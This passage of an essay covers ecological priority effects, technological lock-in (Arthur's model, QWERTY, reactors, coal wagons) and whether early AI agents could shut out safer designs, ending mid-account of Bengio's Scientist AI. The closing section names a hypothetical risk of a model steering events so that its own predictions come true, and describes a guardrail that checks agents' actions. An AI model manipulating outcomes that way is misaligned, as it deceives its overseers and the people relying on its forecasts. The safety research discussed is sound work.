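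Experiments suggest that evolution can strengthen or weaken priority effects. Morita and Yamamichi cite one with two species of archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. Adaptation by the early species reduced the later one's abundance by 63%, compared with simultaneous arrival and no adaptation. They also cite work on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which evolving together for a short period weakened priority effects. The excluded species may adapt too, as the resistant nectar yeasts did.

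According to Stroud and colleagues, monopolization is most likely when later species are poorly suited to the place or spread slowly, because the first species then has time to adapt. A competitor that arrives soon or is already well adapted can prevent it. Monopolization can also lead to niche modification. Stanford University's *Evolutionary dynamics*, a summary of work by Fukami's laboratory, describes microbial experiments in which early immigrants evolved to alter their environment and so affected which later immigrants could settle.

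### Predicting how strong the effect will be

Vannette and Fukami argue in *Historical contingency in species interactions* that ecologists could better predict the strength of priority effects by dividing a species' niche into three parts. Overlap is how far two species use the same resources. Impact is how much the early species changes its environment, including by using up resources. Requirement is how sharply the later species' growth responds to such changes. They expect priority effects to be stronger when any of the three is greater.

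In these terms, warm-season grasses have a high impact on soil nitrogen, but legumes have a low requirement for it because they have another source. Nectar bacteria have a high impact on acidity. The yeast's requirement is high when it has few cells, and evolution in acidic nectar lowered that requirement. Overlap explains why the bee-gut strains compete so closely, but it explains less about the effect of acidic nectar, which could harm a yeast that shared no food with the bacteria.

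Vannette and Fukami (2013), in *Multiple niche components predict the strength of priority effects*, tested the idea on yeasts in four artificial nectars that differed in harshness and resource supply. Overlap explained 23% of the variation in the strength of priority effects, the early yeast's impact 11% and the later yeast's requirement 6.7%. The harshness of the nectar explained a further 5.8%, with stronger effects in mild nectar. Together, these figures add up to less than half of the variation.

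Priority effects tend to be stronger between close relatives, but the three parts still predict their strength twice as well as relatedness does, according to *Niche-based predictions*, another summary from Fukami's laboratory at Stanford University. Closely related species may need different things, and distantly related ones may be highly sensitive to each other's waste.

### Who fills a role and which roles exist

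A habitat offers a set of roles, or ways for a species to live there, and preemption mainly changes which species or strain fills each role. Bees that received the two bacterial communities in opposite orders ended up with largely different strains, but most still had all 12 species. Which strains a bee has can still matter to it, because strains of the same species can differ in which carbohydrates they break down and whether they make substances that affect the nervous system.

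Modification can change which roles are available to later species. A desert shrub creates a shaded place for annuals that could not live in the open, and acidic nectar removes an opportunity for yeast that arrives in small numbers. Modification can also affect species that do not compete with the microbes, such as the hummingbirds that drank less of the acidic nectar when Chappell and colleagues used nectar at pH 2. They found no such effect in other years at pH 3.2, so the nectar may have to become very acidic before it repels the birds.

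The two mechanisms often occur together. Nectar yeast, for instance, uses up amino acids and also makes the nectar somewhat more acidic. Stroud and colleagues list the relative importance of the two mechanisms in different habitats as an open question.

For AI, the distinction separates two claims that need different evidence. An early assistant might hold the customers and budgets that a safer assistant of the same kind would need, which would resemble preemption. Alternatively, early agents might lead firms to build services with no step at which a person can approve an action, leaving no role for a design that waits for approval, whichever company offered it. Withdrawing the early product could free its customers in the first case. In the second, the services would remain, as the acid remained in the nectar after the researchers filtered out the bacteria.

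## What makes priority effects last or fade

One of the two requirements in Fukami's 2015 review is that early arrivals must multiply quickly relative to the rate at which new species arrive. As an invented example, suppose 100 yeast cells land in a flower that can hold 100,000, and their number doubles every day. Bacteria that arrive two days later meet only 400 yeast cells, so the yeast's head start matters little. If the bacteria arrive after ten days, the flower is already full. The same yeast could therefore produce a strong priority effect in a flower that hummingbirds seldom visit and almost none in one they visit often.

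The other requirement concerns the species pool. A change in arrival order makes no lasting difference if one species beats all the others from any starting position, or if each lives on a different resource. Ecologists have not settled whether a larger pool makes arrival order matter more. *Regional Processes Mediate Ecological Selection and the Distribution of Plant Diversity* sets out both arguments. A larger pool allows more arrival orders (three species can arrive in six orders, six species in 720), which should make the order matter more. But it is also more likely to include a species well suited to each spot, which could win there regardless of when it arrived. The question is hard to answer because pool size and immigration rate tend to vary together.

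### The place and its surroundings

Productive habitats should strengthen priority effects because early arrivals grow faster there. But they may also give late species more ways to survive, which would weaken the effects. Experimental results are mixed. The nectar yeasts that Grainger and colleagues tested showed priority effects more often when the nectar had more sugar, but the riverside plants that Fukami and colleagues discussed showed stronger effects in dry soil, where plants presumably grow more slowly.

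A small patch fills sooner than a large one, so the same head start should matter more there. Fukami and Nakajima (2011), in *Community assembly*, describe an experiment in which microbial communities with different arrival histories differed for 20 to 40 generations and then converged. How much they differed depended on the size of the ecosystem. In *Patch size drives colonization by aquatic insects, with minor priority effects*, insects responded mainly to patch size, and a species already living there made little difference.

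Predators can weaken or strengthen priority effects. An early predator that eats the strongest competitors can make room for species those competitors would have excluded. An early dragonfly larva that eats later ones increases the advantage of its head start.

Isolation gives the first arrivals more time to establish themselves, because competitors come rarely. It also gives excluded species fewer chances to try again. A steady supply of immigrants matters even if nearly all of them fail, because some will be present when a resident dies or a fire clears the ground. In Gleason's burned forest, the hardwoods returned because nearby stands still supplied seed.

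The outside supply can run out. If a species is rare across a whole region and loses in most patches, it may disappear from all of them, leaving the patches alike with only its competitor. In Wittmann and Fukami's model, rapid evolution prevents this most effectively when local communities are small and few migrants move between them.

Disturbance kills residents, which gives excluded species an opening, but it also clears the ground, so arrival order matters again. In another microbial experiment that Fukami and Nakajima describe, the frequency of disturbance affected how many different communities developed, but the size and even the direction of this effect depended on when the researchers measured it.

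Most of the experimental evidence on these conditions comes from microbes. *Understanding historical contingency in community assembly*, a conference summary of such experiments, lists species pool size, disturbance, ecosystem size and productivity among the factors researchers have studied. Evidence for the role of continued supply from outside comes more from models and from observations like Gleason's.

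### When the temperature varies

Tucker and Fukami (2014), in *Environmental variability counteracts priority effects to facilitate species coexistence*, tested whether a changing environment weakens priority effects. They used two yeasts and two bacteria from monkeyflower nectar and grew them in pairs of small tubes, each holding ten microlitres of artificial nectar. They added all four species together, the yeasts 48 hours before the bacteria, or the bacteria 48 hours before the yeasts. They combined each order with four temperature regimes, all of which averaged 15°C:

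| Temperature regime | First tube | Second tube |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15°C | 15°C |
| Different between tubes | 10°C | 20°C |
| Changing daily | 5 to 25°C | 5 to 25°C |
| Different between tubes and changing daily | 0 to 20°C | 10 to 30°C |

Each of the 12 combinations had four replicates and ran for 32 days, about as long as a monkeyflower plant blooms. Every four days, the researchers replaced nine-tenths of the nectar to imitate old flowers wilting and new ones opening. They also exchanged a little nectar between the paired tubes, as a feeding hummingbird might.

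When all four species arrived together, the yeast *Metschnikowia* and the bacterium *Gluconobacter* survived at both constant and variable temperatures. When the yeasts arrived first, only *Metschnikowia* survived at a constant temperature, but *Gluconobacter* also survived, in low numbers, if the temperature differed between the tubes and changed daily.

The opposite order gives weaker support to the idea that variation protects late arrivals. When the bacteria came first, only *Gluconobacter* survived at constant temperature, but *Asaia*, the other bacterium, also survived when the temperature varied. However, *Asaia* had arrived early too, and the late yeasts still died out. Variation stopped one species from taking over completely in both orders, but it helped a late arrival survive in only one of them.

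Changes in temperature over time seemed to matter more than differences between the tubes. This makes sense because populations grow by multiplication. A population that quadruples every day grows 16-fold in two days, while one that grows six-fold on a warm day and doubles on a cold day grows only 12-fold, although its average daily factor is also four. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the daily factors, which fluctuations lower even when the ordinary average stays the same. An early species that grows more slowly leaves more food for later ones and changes the nectar less.

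The fluctuations probably hurt the yeast more than the bacterium. In a separate test, *Metschnikowia* grew well at 22 and 28°C but hardly at all at 5, 13 or 33°C, while *Gluconobacter* was less sensitive to temperature. Tucker and Fukami also checked whether particular temperatures, rather than the variation itself, could explain the result. For the regime with only daily changes, calculations from the growth curves predicted an advantage for the bacterium only if they included the effect of fluctuation. For the regime with both kinds of variation, they predicted an advantage with or without that effect, so the specific temperatures may have helped the bacterium.

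It is unclear whether the late bacterium would have survived indefinitely. The two species could coexist only unstably in Tucker and Fukami's mathematical model, and the researchers suggest that regularly replacing the nectar may have kept the tubes from reaching equilibrium. They present slower growth as one plausible explanation.

Another possible explanation is the storage effect, in which a species survives bad periods as dormant cells, seeds or long-lived adults and multiplies in good ones. Some nectar yeasts may have dormant stages. *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022) includes a three-species model in which, if the environment is constant, starting conditions determine which of two species dies out. If the number of offspring they can produce fluctuates, the storage effect can keep both alive. The effect may be modest in the wild. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in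 competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) cites an estimate for tropical trees in Panama in which the effect is weaker than classic mechanisms such as the division of resources.

Random variation in births and deaths doesn't necessarily remove a priority effect. In the same flour-beetle work, the winner depended on starting numbers whether or not the model included this randomness.

Environmental variation can also strengthen priority effects. Suppose species A outcompetes species B at a constant temperature, regardless of which arrives first. If temperature fluctuations slow A's growth more than B's, the fitness difference between them shrinks, and they may become so evenly matched that whichever arrives first wins, a priority effect that did not exist at constant temperature. To predict whether variation will strengthen or weaken a priority effect, an ecologist has to know how each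 species responds to the changing conditions.

### Swedish meadows and flour beetles

Two experiments published in 2026 examined what happens to a head start over time. Van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2026), in *Germination speed modulates priority effects*, sowed ten fast-germinating and ten slow-germinating meadow species at one site in southern Sweden and one in the north. Each site had 20 plots of 70 square metres. The team sowed the fast group three weeks before the slow group in some plots and three weeks after it in others. In the remaining plots they sowed both groups together, on either the early or the late date. They followed the vegetation from 2021 to 2024.

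To measure the effect of sowing one group first, they calculated a score for each species:

ES = (A_seq − A_sim) / (A_seq + A_sim)

A_seq is the species' abundance when the two groups were sown at different times. A_sim is its abundance when both groups were sown together, on the date that species was sown in the staggered treatment. Matching the dates separates the effect of competitors' timing from the effect of sowing earlier or later in the season. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and 0.5 means the species was three times as abundant with staggered sowing as with simultaneous sowing.

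The slow group gained more from being sown first than the fast group did, and its advantage grew over the years at both sites. The team had expected the strongest priority effects when the fast group was sown first, because its seedlings would have the longest lead. At the northern site, early sowing helped the fast group in the first year, but the benefit then disappeared. The fast group needed a head start less, since it came to dominate the plots where both groups were sown together. Among the nectar yeasts, too, early arrival mattered most to the weaker competitors.

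The head start had larger effects in the north. In the fourth year, the northern plots still differed by sowing order, and arriving late had become a greater disadvantage for both groups. In the south, unsown plants dominated at first, then the fast group took over regardless of sowing order. The northern site produced nearly twice as much plant matter (780 grams per square metre compared with 420), which fits the idea that productivity strengthens priority effects. But it also had longer winters and a shorter growing season, and the southern site had a very dry June in the first year. Two sites are too few to separate these causes. The team suggests that late plants may gather fewer resources before the cold, so each long winter increases their disadvantage.

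Sowing density made little difference, although half the species in each group received nine times as many seeds as the others. This is weak evidence that numbers don't matter, because the species germinated at very different rates. One species sown at 30 seeds per square metre had 80% germination, and another sown at 270 had 10%, which gives about 24 and 27 seedlings per square metre.

Zou and Rudolf let flour beetles breed for one, two or three generations (36, 72 or 108 days), using 414 vials in total. They had reason to expect the effect of arrival time to weaken. In the first generation, all the early species' larvae are older and larger than their rivals. Once both species have bred, each population contains a mix of ages, which should dilute the original size difference.

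The results only partly supported this. The competition coefficients did not weaken consistently, but the fitness differences and destabilizing differences calculated from them varied much less with arrival time after two or three generations than after one. Even then, the calculations generally predicted that one species would exclude the other if either arrived early. The effect of arrival time may have weakened because the confused flour beetle lays more eggs than its rival, the red flour beetle. If enough of its young survive the first generation, they can partly make up for the eggs the rival eats.

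The plants and the beetles may differ because of how they keep an early advantage. A perennial plant that gets ahead in its first summer can keep its roots and its place for years, so its lead can grow. Among the beetles, breeding soon fills both populations with individuals that never had the head start. Four years may also be less than a generation for some meadow plants, so the advantage in the Swedish meadow could still shrink.

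### How long a temporary difference can last

Simulations can follow a community for much longer. Fukami and Nakajima modelled a ring of 2,000 cells, each with room for one plant. Every year, each of 30 species had a 5% chance of sending in 20 seeds, and established plants produced seeds of their own. A plant kept its cell until it died, which happened with a probability of 10% or 50% a year. The species with the highest score among those whose seeds reached an empty cell then took it:

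C = 1 − |H − R| + fn

H is the condition of the cell and R is the condition that suits the species best, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable n is the number of adjacent cells that already hold the same species (0, 1 or 2), and f is the strength of plant-soil feedback, in which plants change the nearby soil to favour their own kind. If f is 0.1 and a species holds both adjacent cells, it gets a bonus of 0.2 and can beat a species better suited to the cell.

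Fukami and Nakajima assembled ten communities from the same species on the same set of cells, but with different immigration histories. The communities eventually approached a single stable state without feedback, but could remain different permanently with it. All of them had settled by year 1600, but at year 60 they were still changing, and differences between them could later disappear. Sixty years was nevertheless 20 times as long as a species needed to reach its full numbers, and each species had arrived three times on average by then. Even at the lower death rate, more than 99% of the plants present at the start of any 60-year period would have died by its end.

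Temporary differences lasted longer when the death rate was low, because cells opened up less often. Two sets of communities that differed only in death rate ended with the same amount of variation, but the gap between them took about 150 years to close. In other comparisons, the set with stronger feedback had less variation after 60 years, because its plants died sooner or its cells varied more, but had more by the end. A large difference between communities today is therefore weak evidence that the difference will be permanent.

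A simpler model of grazed vegetation shows how close a temporary difference can come to a permanent one:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − cx²/(x² + 1)

Here x is the amount of vegetation, K is the most the land can support and c is the maximum grazing rate. When c is 1.60, vegetation always recovers after a disturbance, but badly damaged plots stall at a low level for a long time. When c is 1.63, plots that start with too little vegetation never recover. An ecologist who visited during the stall could easily mistake a slow recovery for a permanent change.

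Modellers can distinguish alternative stable states from slow convergence to a single state by running a simulation for longer. *Alternative states in plant communities driven by a life-history tradeoff* (2018) counted a priority effect if annual plants ended up in the majority when they started common but in the minority when they started rare. The study treated effects that remained after 1,000 time steps as alternative stable states, and acknowledged that those seen in shorter runs might only reflect slow convergence.

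Field ecologists can seldom wait long enough to see whether priority effects last or fade. Fukami and Nakajima report that in an experiment in Californian vernal pools, which fill with water for part of the year, differences due to planting history were apparent for only the first three years. On an abandoned farm field, communities were still converging slowly after nine years.

### Permanent consequences of a temporary effect

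If a riverbank community needs centuries to settle but a flood clears it every 60 years, its final state is a poor guide to what grows there. Stanford University's *Transient states* says that many real communities are still changing long after their last major disturbance.

A temporary difference can also cause changes that outlast it. In the monkeyflower, microbes alter the nectar, which can affect how many seeds the plant produces. According to Stanford University's *Functional consequences*, changes in pollinator visits can alter which microbes reach later flowers. The first microbes in one flower may therefore affect other flowers after that flower has wilted.

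Evolution can make a passing advantage permanent. Stroud and colleagues point out that species may evolve while a community is assembling and so change the state it is heading toward. Stanford University's *Evolutionary dynamics* summarizes theoretical work suggesting that rapid evolution can maintain strong priority effects that would otherwise disappear, as can happen in monopolization. Extinction can also make a temporary effect permanent. If a species dies out everywhere while an incumbent is suppressing it, it cannot return when the incumbent weakens.

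### What experiments have not followed

Few experiments follow slow-breeding species long enough to show which of these happens. In Zou and Rudolf's review, 42% of the experiments they could classify by length lasted one generation or less. Another 47% lasted more than five generations, but most of these used microbes, plankton or other fast-breeding organisms. Land plants were the most common subject, with 79 studies, but only 11 of those were long-term.

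Researchers therefore have to combine two kinds of incomplete evidence. Short experiments on frogs or meadow plants can show how an early start changes their size or growth, but researchers need a model to predict the effect on later generations. Long experiments on microbes track how communities develop over many generations but seldom measure how the organisms' traits change.

### Conditions for persistence and fading

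Priority effects are more likely to last when:

- Early species fill or alter the place before competitors arrive. Experiments with nectar microbes support this.
- The competitors are closely matched and harm each other more than themselves. Theory predicts this, and the nectar-yeast experiments support it.
- Residents live a long time, or their changes to the place outlast them. The evidence includes simulations and the experiment with filtered acidic nectar.
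- Excluded species arrive rarely or in small numbers. The killer-yeast experiment supports the role of numbers, but the role of rare arrival is mainly theoretical.

They are more likely to fade when:

- The late species is much the stronger competitor. Experiments with nectar yeasts support this.
- Residents die often while excluded species keep arriving. This comes mainly from simulations.
- Conditions fluctuate in ways that slow the early species more than the late one. Tucker and Fukami's experiment supports this for one of the two staggered orders.
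- Breeding dilutes an early advantage in size or age. Theory predicts this, and the flour beetles support it in part.

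## From species to technologies: increasing returns and lock-in

Technologies can exclude one another much as closely matched species do. Many become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Engineers learn from each installation and improve the next, and users benefit when more people have compatible equipment. An early lead can then grow until new users have no reason to choose anything else. This lock-in can happen even when an alternative would work as well or better.

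The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall saw that if several firms' costs fall as they grow, one of them will take the whole market, but he could not say which. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) built a model in which small chance events determine the winner.

### Arthur's model, step by step

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People need a replacement when their old equipment wears out, which happens to one person at a time and in random order. Each person chooses whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them belong to a group that leans toward A, and half to a group that leans toward B. With illustrative numbers, the values are:

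| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group that prefers A | 1.0 + 0.01n_A | 0.8 + 0.01n_B |
| Group that prefers B | 0.8 + 0.01n_A | 1.0 + 0.01n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, so every earlier adoption adds 0.01.

At first, everyone follows their own preference. A's lead, n_A − n_B, therefore rises or falls by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. Suppose that A happens to pull ahead. People who prefer B will choose A anyway once

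0.8 + 0.01n_A > 1.0 + 0.01n_B

or, rearranged, once n_A − n_B is more than 20. When the lead reaches 21, both groups choose A, every choice adds to the lead, and B gets no more adopters. If B gets 21 ahead, it shuts out A in the same way. One of the two is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can predict which from the groups' preferences alone.

The average time to lock-in can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is d, the next adoption changes it to d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of those two squares is d² + 1. The square therefore grows by one per adoption on average. Lock-in happens when the lead reaches 21, so the average wait is 21², or 441 adoptions. If each earlier adoption adds only 0.005, the lead has to reach 41, and the average wait is 41², or 1,681 adoptions, almost four times as long.

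Even before lock-in, a small lead raises a technology's chance of winning. When A is 10 ahead, it is 11 steps from winning and 31 from losing, so its chance of winning is 31/42, or about 74%.

In Arthur's model, the two technologies start together, so early luck rather than arrival order decides the winner. The model produces a priority effect if only A is available at first. Both groups must then adopt A, and 21 adoptions are enough to shut B out. If B appears after 100 adoptions, its basic value must exceed 1.8, instead of the original 1.0, to attract even the people who lean toward it. The same head start would let B shut out A, so the model has the mutual non-invasibility that makes arrival order decisive between species.

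Increasing returns can also exclude a technology that would have been better for everyone. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argued that an economy can become locked in to an inefficient path. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert reproduces an example in which everybody has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each adopter chooses A, so B never gets the adopters it needs to improve. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. If B had been the only option until more than 20 people adopted it, nobody would have switched to A.

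Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. When both competitors have diminishing returns, people turn to whichever is behind, and early luck has no effect on their eventual shares. Two technologies can also share a market if their benefits from further adoption run out, or if they suit different conditions. The ring frame and the mule, both cotton-spinning machines, coexisted into the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but needed particular grades of cotton, while the mule could spin a wider range. This resembles the coexistence of species that use different resources.

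### What simulations add

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters. They set the basic values further apart, at 0.8 and 0.2, so with a benefit of 0.01 per adoption, a technology needed a lead of more than 60 adopters for lock-in. All ten runs headed for lock-in, although not all of them reached it before the adopters ran out. With the benefit halved to 0.005, lock-in often did not occur.

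This is because, in the random-walk calculation, halving the benefit raises the average wait for lock-in from 61², or 3,721 adoptions, to 121², or 14,641, which is longer than the simulation. The standard formula for such walks implies that about 5% of markets would still be undecided after 10,000 adoptions with the full benefit, and about 55% with half. Weaker network benefits therefore delay lock-in in this model but do not prevent it, and a market that two technologies still share may not have had time to lock in.

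Lock-in also depends on people noticing and acting on small differences. A lead of 61 is large among the first few hundred adopters but tiny among 10,000. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that people ignored any lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their own preference, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. It also became rare when people switched from their preferred technology only for a gain of at least 5%.

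The same researchers tested whether a breakthrough could rescue the losing technology. Once the market had passed 2,000 adopters and the leader held two-thirds of it, they multiplied the loser's basic value by ten and divided the leader's by ten. This never broke the lock-in, although a further tenfold change did. By then the leader was at least 660 adopters ahead, which was worth at least 6.6 to each new user.

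Halving the benefit that each earlier adoption added to the leader reversed the lock-in, because a technology with twice as many users but half the benefit per user has no network advantage. In this model, a newcomer may therefore gain more from weakening the incumbent's network advantage than from being a much better product.

Arthur wrote in 1983 that whether his results applied to the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven". The best-known test case is the typewriter keyboard.

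### QWERTY and its critics

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the metal bars of his typewriter from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took on the machine in 1873, but it sold poorly. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors had by then found ways to avoid the jamming, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

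David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which teachers adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its start in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had, so each group's choice of QWERTY made it more attractive to the other. Retraining a typist was expensive, but changing a machine's layout had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began offering QWERTY as an option.

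David went further and said that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". He compared QWERTY with a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak and Dealey's design repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote the 1944 Navy study. He and Dealey also stood to earn licence fees if the keyboard succeeded. In 1956, a US government test with 20 typists found no justification for switching federal employees to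 the Dvorak keyboard.

Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY was an excellent solution for the machines of its time. These machines jammed when a typist struck in succession two letters whose type bars hung side by side. Typing the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would produce 146 such pairs with the 1873 version of QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout.

This evidence undermines the idea that QWERTY was a poor design that won by accident, but it does not refute David's explanation of why the layout lasted. QWERTY outlived the machines that made it useful. Galbraith and Kay reply that computer users can now change their layout with software, yet almost all of them keep QWERTY. But David had already argued that changing the machine was the cheap part. A typist who switches has to relearn the keys and will still find QWERTY on other people's computers.

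Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of typing schools, but also finds David's evidence for how QWERTY won inconclusive. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. This is more than Liebowitz and Margolis allow but far less than Dvorak's supporters claimed.

QWERTY is therefore reasonable evidence that trained users can keep a standard in place after its original purpose has gone, but poor evidence that lock-in excluded something much better. Anyone who claims that lock-in has shut out a safer AI design needs to show both how the lock-in happened and that the design is better, preferably with tests that its inventors did not run.

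### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is an example more closely related to safety. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used their history to illustrate how increasing returns can let a possibly inferior technology dominate. As Puffert summarizes the argument, engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors, and governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War, when demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers' experience with the first plants then made light water the sensible choice for later ones.

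Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Light water's advantage seems to have come from heavy early development and fast accumulation of experience rather than simply from arriving first, much as a fast-growing species can overtake one that arrived slightly earlier.

Some writers conclude that this history deprived the world of safer reactors. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (Understanding Society, 2018) asserts that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

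Cowan, in Puffert's summary, concludes more cautiously that there are scientific and engineering reasons to believe other designs might have been superior if they had received equal development. Puffert presents this judgement in terms of efficiency, not accident risk. A cheaper reactor is not necessarily safer, so evidence about cost cannot settle which design is safer.

A fair comparison would need the accident record of an alternative that companies had built and operated on a similar scale. If lock-in occurred, it is also why no such record exists. In a later reply to critics, David acknowledged that judging the economic cost of path dependence (the lasting influence of past choices) involves difficult assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Safety is at least as hard to judge, because operators discover some faults only after years of use, and a design that looks safer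 on paper has not yet been used in the way the incumbent has.

The reactor case is therefore good evidence that early deployment can concentrate learning on one design, but much weaker evidence that a safer design lost as a result.

### How Britain replaced its coal wagons

Lock-in can end, though British railways carried coal in small wagons long after larger ones had become practical. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the small wagons in 1915. Railways had built their terminals, tracks and shunting yards to suit them, so a company would have saved little by replacing just a few.

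The problem was worse because many wagons belonged to the collieries, and regulations required the railways to either carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners substantial compensation. The railways would therefore have borne much of the cost of modernization without receiving enough of the benefit.

Historians disagree about how wasteful the wagons were. According to Puffert, Van Vleck argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries and saved them the cost of road haulage. Scott later found that few customers benefited in this way. He estimated that modern wagons under railway control, with matching infrastructure, would have reduced railway operating costs by about 56%.

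The small wagons survived until the government nationalized both the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War. They were then replaced quickly, which required no breakthrough in wagon design. Replacing them became worthwhile once changes in rules and ownership meant that whoever paid for the new wagons also gained from them.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an inferior technology persists only where replacing it would cost more than it is worth. Puffert agrees that this was true of the wagons for many years, but points out that the rules on ownership made the costs so high. Nobody has established whether the savings would also have justified the cost of changing those rules earlier. Either way, the delay lasted at least three decades after Veblen's complaint. In ecological terms, it was an expensive alternative transient state.

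### Matching the terms

Arthur himself drew a comparison with biology. In a passage that Snarkmarket's *The murmur of the snarkmatrix…* quotes, he likened increasing returns to the founder effect in genetics, in which the genes of a few first settlers shape a whole later population. The ecological terms correspond to technological ones roughly as follows:

| Ecology | Technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
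| Species | A technology or design, whichever firms sell it | The QWERTY layout, which many manufacturers used |
| Habitat | The uses and buyers that technologies compete for | Offices that need typewriters |
| Growth | Further adoption, and the improvements that come with it | New reactors that benefit from experience with earlier ones |
| Immigration | Launches of new designs and repeated attempts to introduce old ones | Efforts to promote the Dvorak keyboard |
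| Niche | What a technology needs from its surroundings, and how it changes them | QWERTY needs trained typists, and its spread leads schools to train more |
| Disturbance | An event that frees buyers or removes the incumbent's support | The nationalization of Britain's railways and mines |

Chemical pest control can change the surroundings in a way that hinders a competing method, much as bacteria do when they sour nectar. Some farmers rely partly on predatory insects instead of chemicals, but pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields can make this impossible. Puffert cites research by Cowan and Gunby in which new pests or pesticide resistance sometimes broke the lock-in.

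### Where the match fails

Companies can copy a rival's technology, which weakens the comparison with species. The makers of rival typewriters put QWERTY on their own machines and stayed in business. Lock-in excluded their keyboard layouts but not their companies or printing mechanisms. Similarly, a safety feature might spread by being copied into an incumbent AI design, even if the design that introduced it failed. That would be enough only if the feature works outside its original design.

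People can also convert one technology into another or make the two compatible. By the time David wrote, the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. This made switching easier, but users still had to learn the Dvorak layout. A converter that let users of a new technology share all the benefits of the old one's network would remove the incumbent's advantage.

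A second difference is that people anticipate the outcome, whereas Arthur's adopters consider only what each technology is worth today. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a supplier who foresees the benefits of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. In the example where A starts at 10 and B at 4, B's supplier would have to offer the first buyer a discount of just over 6. The discount would shrink with each sale and disappear after about 20 sales, and the total would be little more than 63. By the ninetieth adoption, B would be worth 21 more than an A that nobody had adopted, so the supplier could easily recover the money by charging later buyers more.

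This remedy works only if someone owns the technology and can foresee how good it will become, which engineers seldom can with an undeveloped design. Foresight can also strengthen lock-in, because a technology may win merely because buyers expect it to. Puffert reports that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed the VHS video system over Betamax because they saw others doing so. Liebowitz and Margolis instead attribute VHS's victory to its longer playing time, since an early Betamax cassette could not hold a whole American football game. If they are right, VHS was the stronger competitor, and the order of adoption mattered less.

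Finally, institutions can coordinate a change that no individual would make alone. North American railways had six track gauges in widespread use by the 1870s. As demand for long-distance traffic grew, companies merged into larger systems or cooperated with their neighbours, and a continental standard soon emerged. Spain, however, has kept its own gauge for most of its network because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Wherever railways have settled on a single gauge, they have chosen one of the earliest, although most engineers have favoured track broader than the world's most common gauge.

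## Which designs are proposed as safer, and how they could lose

Anyone who claims that early AI systems will shut out a safer design has to say which design they mean. The incumbent in these arguments is usually the general-purpose agent, a large model that developers train to imitate human writing, reward for responses people approve of, and then allow to carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers have proposed several alternatives. Some exist mainly on paper, and others are already used, but only for small jobs.

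### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks the danger lies in AI systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, as a weather model estimates the chance of rain. Scientists could use it in research, and it could also serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions.

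*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers would train Scientist AI. They would first label their data so that the model can tell claims from facts. An article's claim that a drug works would become "this author wrote that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as observed facts. The model would then have to explain why the author wrote the sentence. One possible explanation is always that the drug works, but the author may also be mistaken or biased. An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would write next, so it may pick up people's motives along with their knowledge, whereas Scientist AI would treat those motives as something to explain.

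Developers would also never reward the model for the effects of its answers. They could not even choose between two versions based on which predicted better after release, because that might favour a version that steers events to make its predictions come true. Separate software would handle any actions and would withhold an answer if the model predicted that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

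The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues ends in an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

probability that training produces a dangerous model ≤ C × R

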